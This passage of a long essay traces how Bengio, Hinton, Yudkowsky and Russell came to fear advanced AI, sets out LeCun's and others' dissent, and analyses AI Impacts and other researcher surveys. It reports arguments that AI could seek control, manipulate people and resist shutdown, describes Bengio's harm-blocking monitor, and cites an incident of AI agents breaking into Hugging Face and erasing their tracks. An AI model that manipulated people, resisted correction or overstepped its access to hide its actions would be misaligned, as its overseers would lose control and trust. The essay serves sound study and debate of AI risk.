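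Bengio has kept much of his hope for AI's benefits. In the FAQ he expects safe AI to help detect pathogens, model the climate and defend computer networks, including against dangerous AI. He told Time that it may be impossible to eliminate the risks, but that reducing them by a factor of ten would be worth doing. He planned to move towards technical safety research.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that is developing what he calls "Scientist AI". Most companies are trying to build agents that pursue goals, but Bengio wants a system that has no goals of its own and estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. It could estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability were too high. By 2026 this research had made him much more optimistic, as he told Fortune. But even if the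 design works, it will protect people only from agents whose developers choose to use it, and getting developers to do so would remain a political problem.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s, when few researchers thought they had a future. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He hoped to learn how the brain works by building computer models of it, and he assumed that making the models more like the brain would improve them. In the PBS interview *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he said he had held that assumption for about 50 years before he changed his mind.

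He gave three reasons for the change. The first was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why jokes were funny, which was his longtime test of whether a machine understood anything. The second was that chatbots had only about a trillion connections between their artificial neurons, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet he estimated that they held thousands of times more knowledge than any person. He concluded that they probably had a better way of storing knowledge in those connections.

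The third reason, which convinced Hinton only a couple of months before the interview, was that digital systems can share what they learn. A neural network stores its learning as the strengths of its connections. A developer can run 10,000 identical copies of a network, give each different data, and combine the changes in their connection strengths, so every copy gets what all the others learned. Two people cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They must use language, which Hinton thinks carries hundreds of bits a second, while the copies exchange trillions. At 100 bits a second, a person would need more than 300 years to pass on a trillion bits.

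Brains have a great advantage in energy use. In an interview with the PBS NewsHour, which Bennett and Cuevas published, Hinton said a brain runs on about 30 watts, while training a large digital system takes something like a megawatt. His second reason is also weaker than it sounds. A chatbot reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so it may know more without learning better, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words. The argument about sharing doesn't have this weakness, because thousands of copies together could learn much faster than a person even if each copy learned more slowly.

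None of this implies that such a system would want to harm anyone. To explain why it might, Hinton uses an argument close to Russell's point about the off switch. Someone who wants to get to the airport adopts a subgoal, such as finding a taxi. An AI system that can set its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. It might then manipulate people into giving it more power without their noticing. Hinton compared this to asking a two-year-old to choose between peas and cauliflower when the child does not realise he could refuse both.

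The biggest change in Hinton's views was how soon he expected machines to become smarter than people. He told The New York Times that he had once thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. By 2023, according to Time, he and Bengio both expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks within 5 to 20 years. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). That week, Lazarus (2023) reported in *The godfather of AI* that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months.

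Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said repeatedly that he thought the company had behaved responsibly. But he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and he did not think it honest to do so while the company was paying him.

Geoffrey Hinton gave two answers within days about whether he regretted his life's work. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. At a conference that week, according to TRT World, he said he had no real regrets, because until very recently he had thought the danger was a long way off. Only the second answer depends on his having been surprised. He also kept his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models, because he expected such models to be useful in medicine and elsewhere.

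Medicine was his main example of what AI could do. He asked NewsHour viewers whether they would prefer a family doctor who had seen a few thousand patients or one who had seen a few hundred million, many of them with the same rare disease. He thought AI would be too useful for anyone to stop, and he refused to sign the open letter that Bengio signed. He wanted spending on control to match spending on capability, and he estimated that 99% was then going to capability and 1% to control.

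Bengio described himself that week as "more on the optimistic side" and Hinton as pessimistic. When PBS asked Hinton whether he was optimistic, he said it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic, because nobody can see that far ahead. He thought it possible that humanity is only a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

In 2023 Hinton said he had no solution, but by August 2025 he had a proposal. He told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, as Fortune (2025) reported. He therefore thought people should stop trying to dominate AI and give it something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only known case of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. According to Entrepreneur, he called this the only good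 outcome and said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct.

In this proposal, he accepts much of what he had feared in 2023. He had compared AI manipulating people to an adult getting a two-year-old to eat vegetables, and two years later his model of safety, a mother and her baby, still put people in the child's position. A mother responds to her baby but also constantly overrules it, and the baby cannot correct her if she is wrong about what is good for it. People would survive because the AI cared about them, but they might still have little say over their future. The AI's builders would also still have to solve the alignment problem to make it care in the right way.

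Hinton's warnings became more urgent in 2026. On 16 September, he and other experts briefed members of Congress in private. Asked afterwards how long lawmakers had to act, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said AI was now designing better AI. He also used the phrase "little Chernobyl" to describe a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face and tried to erase their tracks.

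He told the reporters that "we need to slow down", though in 2023 he had thought it unrealistic to ask for a six-month pause. He can think that nobody will stop AI and also that governments should slow it, without contradiction, but his emphasis has clearly changed. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited members of both parties to the briefing. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), only one Republican came, John Kennedy of Louisiana, who said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity would deserve serious attention.

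### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Before Yudkowsky became one of the people most afraid of superintelligence, he wanted it as soon as possible. He told the story in a series of 2008 posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about rationality. He had grown up on science fiction with a strong faith in technology, and by 1996, as a teenager, he had decided to devote his life to bringing about superintelligence. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with that aim.

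The young Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would understand morality better than people do and would therefore act morally. He later added what he took to be a proof that building one was the right thing to do, if anything was. He reasoned that if anything is truly right, a superintelligence will discover it and do it, and if nothing is, then nothing is lost by building one.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he had mistakenly assumed that if something is right, the argument for it must persuade any mind that is clever enough. But a machine could understand exactly what people mean by "right" and have no motive to do it, much as a person can understand the rules of chess without wanting to play.

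He changed his mind while working on a technical problem, not in response to a new AI system. Around 2000 he began to consider how to give a machine a morality, in case his proof was wrong. The more he worked on this, the more ways he found for it to go badly. For a while he shifted his position little by little without admitting he had been wrong, which he calls "fighting a rearguard action against the truth". By about 2002 he saw a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards particular outcomes, and he saw nothing in the process itself that would make those outcomes good. He realised that his earlier plan could have destroyed the world if it had worked.

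He did not give up on superintelligence at the time, but turned to what he called "Friendly AI", the problem of building a machine whose goals would reliably be good for people. The institute changed direction with him. His present call for a ban came much later, after he lost confidence that anyone would solve the problem in time.

He wrote the posts at least six years after most of the events, and he refers to his younger selves in the third person, with the year attached. Because he wrote them as lessons about how clever people fool themselves, his account may be tidier than what happened. His original enthusiasm is not in doubt, however, because he had published it in the 1990s.

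### Stuart Russell

Russell's worry grew out of a question about the purpose of his field. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook. Its last chapter has a section titled "What if we do succeed?" Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the section mentioned possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. Researchers had spent decades trying to make machines intelligent but had hardly asked what would happen if they succeeded.

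By 2013 Russell had decided that the question was urgent. In a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, he listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies in a disaster such as an asteroid impact, medicine ends ageing, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose AI because it could help people avoid disasters, end ageing and travel faster than light, if those last two were possible. But he also said that its invention might be the last event in human history.

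He illustrates the field's lack of preparation with an imaginary email. An alien civilisation writes to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. (Hinton has used a similar image, but in his version the aliens have already landed and people have not quite noticed, because they speak such good English.)

Russell has high hopes for AI. Bengio's essay cites Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $14 quadrillion, based on giving everyone in the world the living standard of a comfortable person in a rich country. Russell wants to achieve this with machines that remain unsure of what people want and therefore defer to them. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to work out how to build such machines.

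He had asked the question himself by 1995, and he seems to have become worried by taking it seriously as AI improved. He describes no shock like the one Bengio had with ChatGPT.

### Evidence, argument and timing

| | What set off the change | Argument that did the work | Remaining hope | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bengio** | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Human-level AI may come within 5 to 20 years, and nobody can yet make an agent controllable | Safe AI that advances science and guards against dangerous AI | Moved into safety research and founded LawZero |
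| **Hinton** | Language models that explained jokes and knew more than any person | Digital systems can pool what they learn, so they may soon surpass people | Better medicine, and AI that cares for people | Left Google and began to warn the public and governments |
| **Yudkowsky** | His own attempt to design a morality for AI | Intelligence does not make a machine moral | Superintelligence, once people know how to make it safe | Turned his institute towards safety and now seeks a ban |
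| **Russell** | A question that his own textbook had left open | A capable machine with the wrong objective will harm people | Prosperity for everyone through machines that defer to them | Founded a research centre at Berkeley |

Bengio and Hinton became worried mainly because new evidence suggested that machines might match people sooner than they had expected. The argument that such machines could escape control was old, and Bengio had read it in 2019. He also says that an argument he had previously only understood came to affect him emotionally, but this happened after he changed his mind about the timeline.

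Researchers can reasonably become much more worried when they expect superintelligence sooner. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if superintelligence arrives, and the chance that it arrives in the next 20 years at 5%. Her estimate of the risk for that period is 0.5%. If she raises the chance of arrival to 90%, the risk becomes 9%, eighteen times as high, even though she thinks superintelligence itself is no more dangerous than before. She also expects to have less time to make it safe.

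But a short timeline is not enough to worry someone who expects superintelligence to be safe. In 1996, Yudkowsky thought it might come soon and was delighted, because he gave almost no weight to a bad outcome. He became afraid when he found a flaw in his own reasoning. Russell also seems to have been moved more by argument than by any particular machine. These accounts suggest that the danger feels pressing only to people who believe both that superintelligence could be disastrous and that it could come soon. Bengio and Hinton did not hold the second belief until 2023.

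These accounts depend on what the four researchers remember or choose to emphasise. People looking back on a change of mind easily remember a gradual shift as a few decisive moments. Bengio's essay is the best evidence because he wrote it within months of changing his mind. Hinton also spoke early, but he says PaLM explained jokes to him a year or two before he went public, so the test he describes as a shock did not alarm him enough to act at the time.

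These four accounts are also not independent evidence. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other, but they had watched the same systems improve, and Bengio had also read Russell's book. By August 2023 he was crediting Hinton for the argument about the advantages of digital hardware. The systems of 2023 could also have misled both men in the same way about how close human-level AI was.

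### Why Yann LeCun was not persuaded

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had followed deep learning as closely as they had, and saw the same chatbots. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He dismisses the danger even though he has high hopes for AI and expects machines to match human intelligence eventually.

One of LeCun's reasons is about timing. He has argued for years that a system that learns mainly by predicting text cannot properly understand the physical world or plan, and that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He found ChatGPT impressive but, unlike Bengio, did not see it as a sign that the gap with human intelligence was closing. He works instead on systems that learn an internal model of how the world behaves. If he is right about language models, human-level AI may take longer, but people will still have to work out how to control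 it if his own method succeeds.

His other main reason would apply whichever method succeeds. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals that competed for status, and a machine would not have that history unless someone deliberately gave it one. LeCun also expects engineers to build limits into AI systems and improve them gradually, as they made jet engines reliable over decades.

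LeCun's point about evolution resembles Andreessen's and has the same weakness, since the machine Hinton describes seeks control only as a means to the goal people gave it. LeCun therefore has to rely on his claim that engineers can build in effective limits, and on the expectation that they will get the chance to correct their mistakes. Engineers improved jet engines this way, but a failed engine does not resist repair. He and Hinton disagree mainly about whether a highly capable system will still allow people to fix it after something goes wrong.

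TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quoted LeCun as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because people will get nearly all their information through AI. Someone with that fear may see strict limits on who can build AI as part of the problem. Bengio proposes such limits in his FAQ, comparing superhuman AI to nuclear technology and calling for international organisations to develop the most powerful systems.

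Like LeCun, Aidan Gomez looked at the same evidence and stayed calm. Gomez, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, told reporters in 2023 that talk of extinction was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. He ran Cohere, the company Hinton had invested in.

The four accounts cannot show how often the arguments persuade the people who consider them, because most researchers who stay calm never say so in public. Someone who reads *Human Compatible*, tries ChatGPT and carries on as before has no dramatic story to tell, and few journalists would ask for one. Suppose that 1,000 researchers reconsidered the danger in 2023, and ten wrote about becoming worried. Those ten essays would look the same whether 50 of the 1,000 had changed their minds or 900 had.

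The researchers' fame makes this sample of accounts even less representative. Hinton was near the end of his career and Bengio had a secure university post, so each could question his life's work without losing his livelihood. A junior researcher at an AI company might have the same doubts but more reason to keep them private.

### The charge that Hinton passed over present harms

Some critics thought Hinton was worried about the wrong thing. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, objected that he had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position there. She was particularly upset about his silence in 2020, when Google pushed out her colleague Timnit Gebru. In comments published by Fortune (2023), Mitchell called it "a privilege" that he could jump past discrimination, hateful language and non-consensual pornography to "worry about something farther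 off".

Gebru had worked on a paper about how language models absorb prejudice from their training text. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounts that Google told its employees to take their names off the paper, and that Gebru lost her job after a dispute over conditions for doing so. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. In earlier research with Joy Buolamwini, she had found that facial analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match, and held her for 11 hours.

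When CNN (2023) asked Hinton whether he wished he had supported Google's critics, he said their concerns were rather different from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over. He added it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests among Google's staff before she left in 2019, found this answer stunning. In Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she argued that AI already threatens the lives and livelihoods of people with less power than Hinton, and that this harm is existential for them. She also thought that people who speak up inside a company need colleagues to defend them, and that Hinton's silence had helped make it safe for Google to punish those who did speak up. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

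He answered the general criticism in later interviews. Three days after the CNN interview, he told the NewsHour that present harms were very important and people should work on them too, and that he only wanted to add another danger to the list. In August he told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", but that being replaced by more intelligent machines was a more serious threat to humanity. He also said he had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he had not commented on her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

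That explains why Hinton stayed out of the dispute over her job, but not why he said so little about the harms she had studied. His reply about priorities is stronger, but only if a machine takeover is a real possibility. Whittaker thinks it is largely made up. She sees no evidence that language models are conscious and points out that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton declined to discuss consciousness because his argument does not depend on it, but his argument does depend on future systems becoming hard to switch off. If Whittaker is right that they will not, there is little reason to rank a takeover first, however bad it would be.

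Bengio rejects the choice between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risks. He had worked on discrimination by AI systems for years before 2023, and in the FAQ he proposes regulating both together, within one framework based on human rights. Hinton had a more tactical reason for concentrating on takeover. He expected governments to cooperate against it, as they did to prevent nuclear war, because it threatens the Chinese, Americans and Europeans alike. The harms that Mitchell and Whittaker describe offer no such common interest, because they fall mostly on people with little power and the companies that could prevent them profit from the technology.

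## Surveys of AI researchers and structured debates between them

Surveys can show how common this mixture of hope and worry is among AI researchers, which the stories of Bengio, Hinton, Yudkowsky and Russell cannot. AI Impacts has asked researchers about both since 2016, and its results suggest that the mixture is common. About a third of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones but still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics dispute the wording of the questions and doubt that the respondents are typical. A larger survey from University College London seems at first to contradict the result.

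### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey. They were all the people it could reach who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them about $50 each, and 2,778 replied. Nearly all answered the five-outcome question about HLMI from the example in the first section. The form gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome.

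In the journal version of their study, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome. That 48% is about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33).

Net optimists, who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, even made up most of the worried group. Across the whole sample, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If 33 of every 100 respondents were net optimists who did so, then net optimists were 33 of those 58, or about 57%.

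Many net pessimists were also hopeful, with 59% giving an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. The 32% of respondents who were not net optimists include both net pessimists and people who gave good and bad outcomes equal total probabilities, so hopeful net pessimists are at most 19% of the sample.

Altogether, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. This figure is weaker evidence than the others because it includes anyone who put even 0.1% in each box. Some people may also have put a few points in each box, whatever they believed, because they disliked leaving one empty. But AI Impacts asked about extinction in a separate question without boxes, and the median answer was 5%, the same as the median for the extremely bad outcome. The box format therefore explains little of the worry, though it may explain some of the 64%.

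Since 2016 the researchers' hopes have changed more than their fears. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% to 70%.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT was released and Bengio and Hinton became alarmed. Other researchers also came to expect powerful AI sooner. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. But their average probability for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These results are compatible because the question about outcomes assumes that HLMI arrives at some point, so a researcher can expect it sooner without thinking it more dangerous.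 Still, if most researchers had reacted to ChatGPT as Bengio did, the average would probably have risen.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

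| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of those invited who replied** | 15% | 10% |
| **Year with a 50% chance of HLMI** | 2047 | 2042 |
| **Median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment** | 5% | 10% |
| **Mean probability of the same** | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| **Gave it at least 10% (three versions of the question combined)** | 47% | 51% |
| **Most optimistic if AI progress were faster than now** | 39% | 34% |
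| **Most optimistic at the current speed** | 27% | 29% |
| **Most optimistic if progress were slower than now** | 35% | 34% |
| **Want more priority for safety research** | 70% | 72% |

The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, mostly because respondents tend to round their answers to 5% or 10% and seldom write anything between. In 2023, about 47% gave at least 10%, weighting the three versions of the question by the number of people who answered each. In 2024 that share passed half, which moved the median to 10%. The share rose by only four or five percentage points, and part of that rise could be chance.

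Researchers who see more danger have not agreed on slowing down, and as in Carlsmith's case, their forecasts are separate from their views on policy. In both surveys, respondents split almost evenly over whether faster or slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9% but remains a minority view among respondents, whose median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is one in ten.

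AI Impacts thinks its survey sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where it finds names. The non-profit Palisade Research has published video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article from SMARTmania, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of these companies, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance was at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, but he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the danger. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say, so the interviews cannot make up for the shortage of these researchers in the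 survey.

### The dispute over wording

Some critics think the survey's questions create the worry they measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that the wording presumes danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the questions with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat to humanity.

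The five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will one day exist, which many researchers doubt. Reporting a doubter's answer without this condition would exaggerate the danger she sees. The separate extinction question doesn't assume HLMI. It covers "future AI advances" of any kind, and its median answer in 2023 was also 5%.

That question mentions extinction, however, and a named danger is easier to imagine. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the question. The first asked about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from any future AI advance. The second asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and the third asked about it within the next 100 years. In 2023, 47% of the first group put the chance at 10% or higher, compared with 51% of the second and 41% of the third.

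Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the event in the second version cannot be more likely than the one in the first. Yet respondents gave it a slightly higher probability. The difference is small enough that it may be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if mentioning a cause makes a disaster seem more plausible. If wording had this effect, it moved the share by a few percentage points, and half the sample would still give 5% or more.

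Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among college graduates outside the field. When they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", estimates of the chance of extinction from AI fell almost a million-fold. This suggests that some people who write 5% mean only "unlikely".

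AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who had not, though they had presumably come across other examples of rare events. The reply makes it likely that most researchers meant roughly what they wrote, though their estimates could still be wrong.

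Researchers' inconsistent answers on timing are a good reason to doubt that their estimates of AI's consequences are accurate to within a few percentage points. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for every *occupation* at 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. In the 2024 survey they were still 56 years apart.

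AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that its survey gradually leads respondents towards predicting extinction. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. AI Impacts also tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood them. But it concedes that the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers quite different futures, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Reporting the results as a 5% or 10% risk of *extinction* therefore overstates what the researchers said.

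### Who replied

Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey, 85% did not take part. If those worried about AI were more likely to respond, they would be overrepresented in the results.

AI Impacts tries to prevent this by leaving risk out of its invitation, which described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance when extinction came up. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

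A stronger check looks at respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times, and who would have had no special reason to seek out a survey about them. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey called the topic a particular interest. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their median answer was around 50%.

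Other gaps in the sample are small or would bias the results in the opposite direction. Women replied at about two thirds of the normal rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Some researchers refuse on principle. When AI Impacts invited people to explain why they were not taking part in 2024, only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what such research might lead to.

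Open Philanthropy (Carlsmith's former employer) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. AI Impacts says that it finds funding easily and has no reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to make the sample fairer. A better safeguard is that it has published the anonymous answers and all the questions, so sceptics can repeat the calculations. Funders can still influence which questions researchers ask.

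These checks make it unlikely that committed activists produced the 5% median, but the majority who didn't respond may still be less worried in some way that nobody has measured. Their views matter much less to whether one person can hold both hope and worry. Of the 2,704 published AI researchers who answered the five-outcome question, almost 900 were net optimists who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and this would be true even if everyone who didn't respond thought AI perfectly safe.

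### The University College London survey

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers for *Visions, Values, Voices* (2025). Fifty-four percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. These findings can seem to contradict the AI Impacts results.

AI Impacts asked researchers for a probability, while the London team asked for their single greatest concern. Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction a 10% chance and are nearly certain that AI will fill the internet with convincing lies. If they all name the lies as their greatest concern, existential risk will get 0% in a survey of greatest concerns, even though every researcher would put the chance of extinction at 10% in a survey of probabilities.

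The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns much as the London respondents did. In 2024, AI Impacts asked how much concern various developments deserve over the next 30 years. For false information such as deepfakes, 83% said "substantial" or "extreme", compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. If respondents could have chosen only one concern, existential risk would probably have come far down this list too.

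Still, the 3% is informative, because extinction would be so much worse than widespread deepfakes that someone who really believed in a 10% chance of it might be expected to put it first. One possible explanation is that researchers worry most about harms they can already see. Bengio understood Russell's argument in 2019 without feeling that it had much to do with him, and many respondents may feel the same way. Another is that respondents often give a figure such as 5% more to say "I can't rule it out" than to state a settled belief. Each explanation is probably true of some people, but neither survey can separate them.

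The 54% and the 68% also measure different opinions. Researchers comparing benefits with risks may consider how large they are as well as how likely, and may be thinking of AI in general, including the systems they use now. The net optimists in the AI Impacts survey only had to think good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, assuming HLMI exists.

AI Impacts considers the London survey the weaker of the two. The survey had a response rate of 4%, AI Impacts says the team's choice of population was not transparent, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms. These criticisms are fair, but they come from the group that runs the competing survey, whose own response rate fell to 10% in its next wave. A low response rate also matters less for a result as lopsided as 3%, since a true figure of 10% would reasonably be read the same way.

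Questions that allow only one answer hide mixed views in other surveys as well. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where people will end up with AI and 17% were pessimistic. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The researcher in the first section who gives good outcomes a 60% chance and extinction a 10% chance would count as an optimist in the 2023 poll and as worried in the 2022 survey, but neither would record both views.

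### Which beliefs go together

For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI.) He asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to common arguments and objections. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and the other saw it as an agent that may escape control. The second group thought safety research was much more important than the first group did.

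Hinton and LeCun also disagree about whether capable AI systems would seek power. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less than 50% likely. A researcher who expects capable systems without that trait has good reason for hope and less reason to fear a takeover, although she may still fear misuse.

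In Field's survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But Field's results suggest that some researchers dismiss arguments they have not encountered.

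Field concludes that people who want to explain AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. That may help, but his survey cannot show that experts worry less because they don't know those concepts. Experts who already find the worry far-fetched have little reason to learn the vocabulary, which would produce the same correlation. With 111 participants, the survey is also a poor guide to the relative sizes of its two clusters among AI experts as a whole.

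Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the major AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive.

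This is Good's intelligence explosion. If the company researchers in these interviews are typical, AI Impacts probably understates how many people in the field expect it, because it reaches too few company researchers. The interviews cannot show whether these researchers know more because they see unreleased systems, or whether people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join such companies.

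A small October 2026 poll by Cybernews, a technology news site, had results similar to those of the larger surveys. It covered 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good or very good effect on humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected a bad or extremely bad one. 63.7% found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

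About 50 people expected a good effect and about 65 found the risk plausible. That makes 115 answers from 103 people, so at least 12 people gave both. The true overlap is probably larger.

The poll is still weak evidence. Even in a random sample of 103, a figure near 50% could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, and researchers whose papers had not been peer reviewed were also eligible. The poll does show that the terms remain unsettled, since 22% of these researchers thought that AGI already exists and 52% thought that it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Almost four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) puts the share of researchers who would slow or stop it at more than half. Both figures are above the 34% of AI Impacts respondents who preferred slower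 progress in 2024, but the questions and samples differ too much to establish a trend.

### Interviews and repeated ratings

A survey records what researchers think when they answer it. Finding out what could change their minds requires giving them arguments or evidence and then asking them again.

In early 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had published at a leading conference. Gates asked them about the benefits and risks they expected, then presented the arguments that a highly capable system might not do exactly what its designers intended and that it would have reasons to avoid being switched off. Some researchers answered that such systems were too far away to worry about, or that developers would test them before relying on them.

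When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. This is a striking result for a talk of about an hour, but Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else, and people may have wanted to be polite to someone who had taken an interest in their views. A "lasting effect" can also be small, or can consist of better reasons to disagree.

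The gap between 51% and 15% fits a pattern in the AI Impacts survey, where researchers seem to find it easier to agree with an argument for worry than to change their research because of it. In 2023, AI Impacts summarised Russell's argument about badly specified objectives for respondents. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

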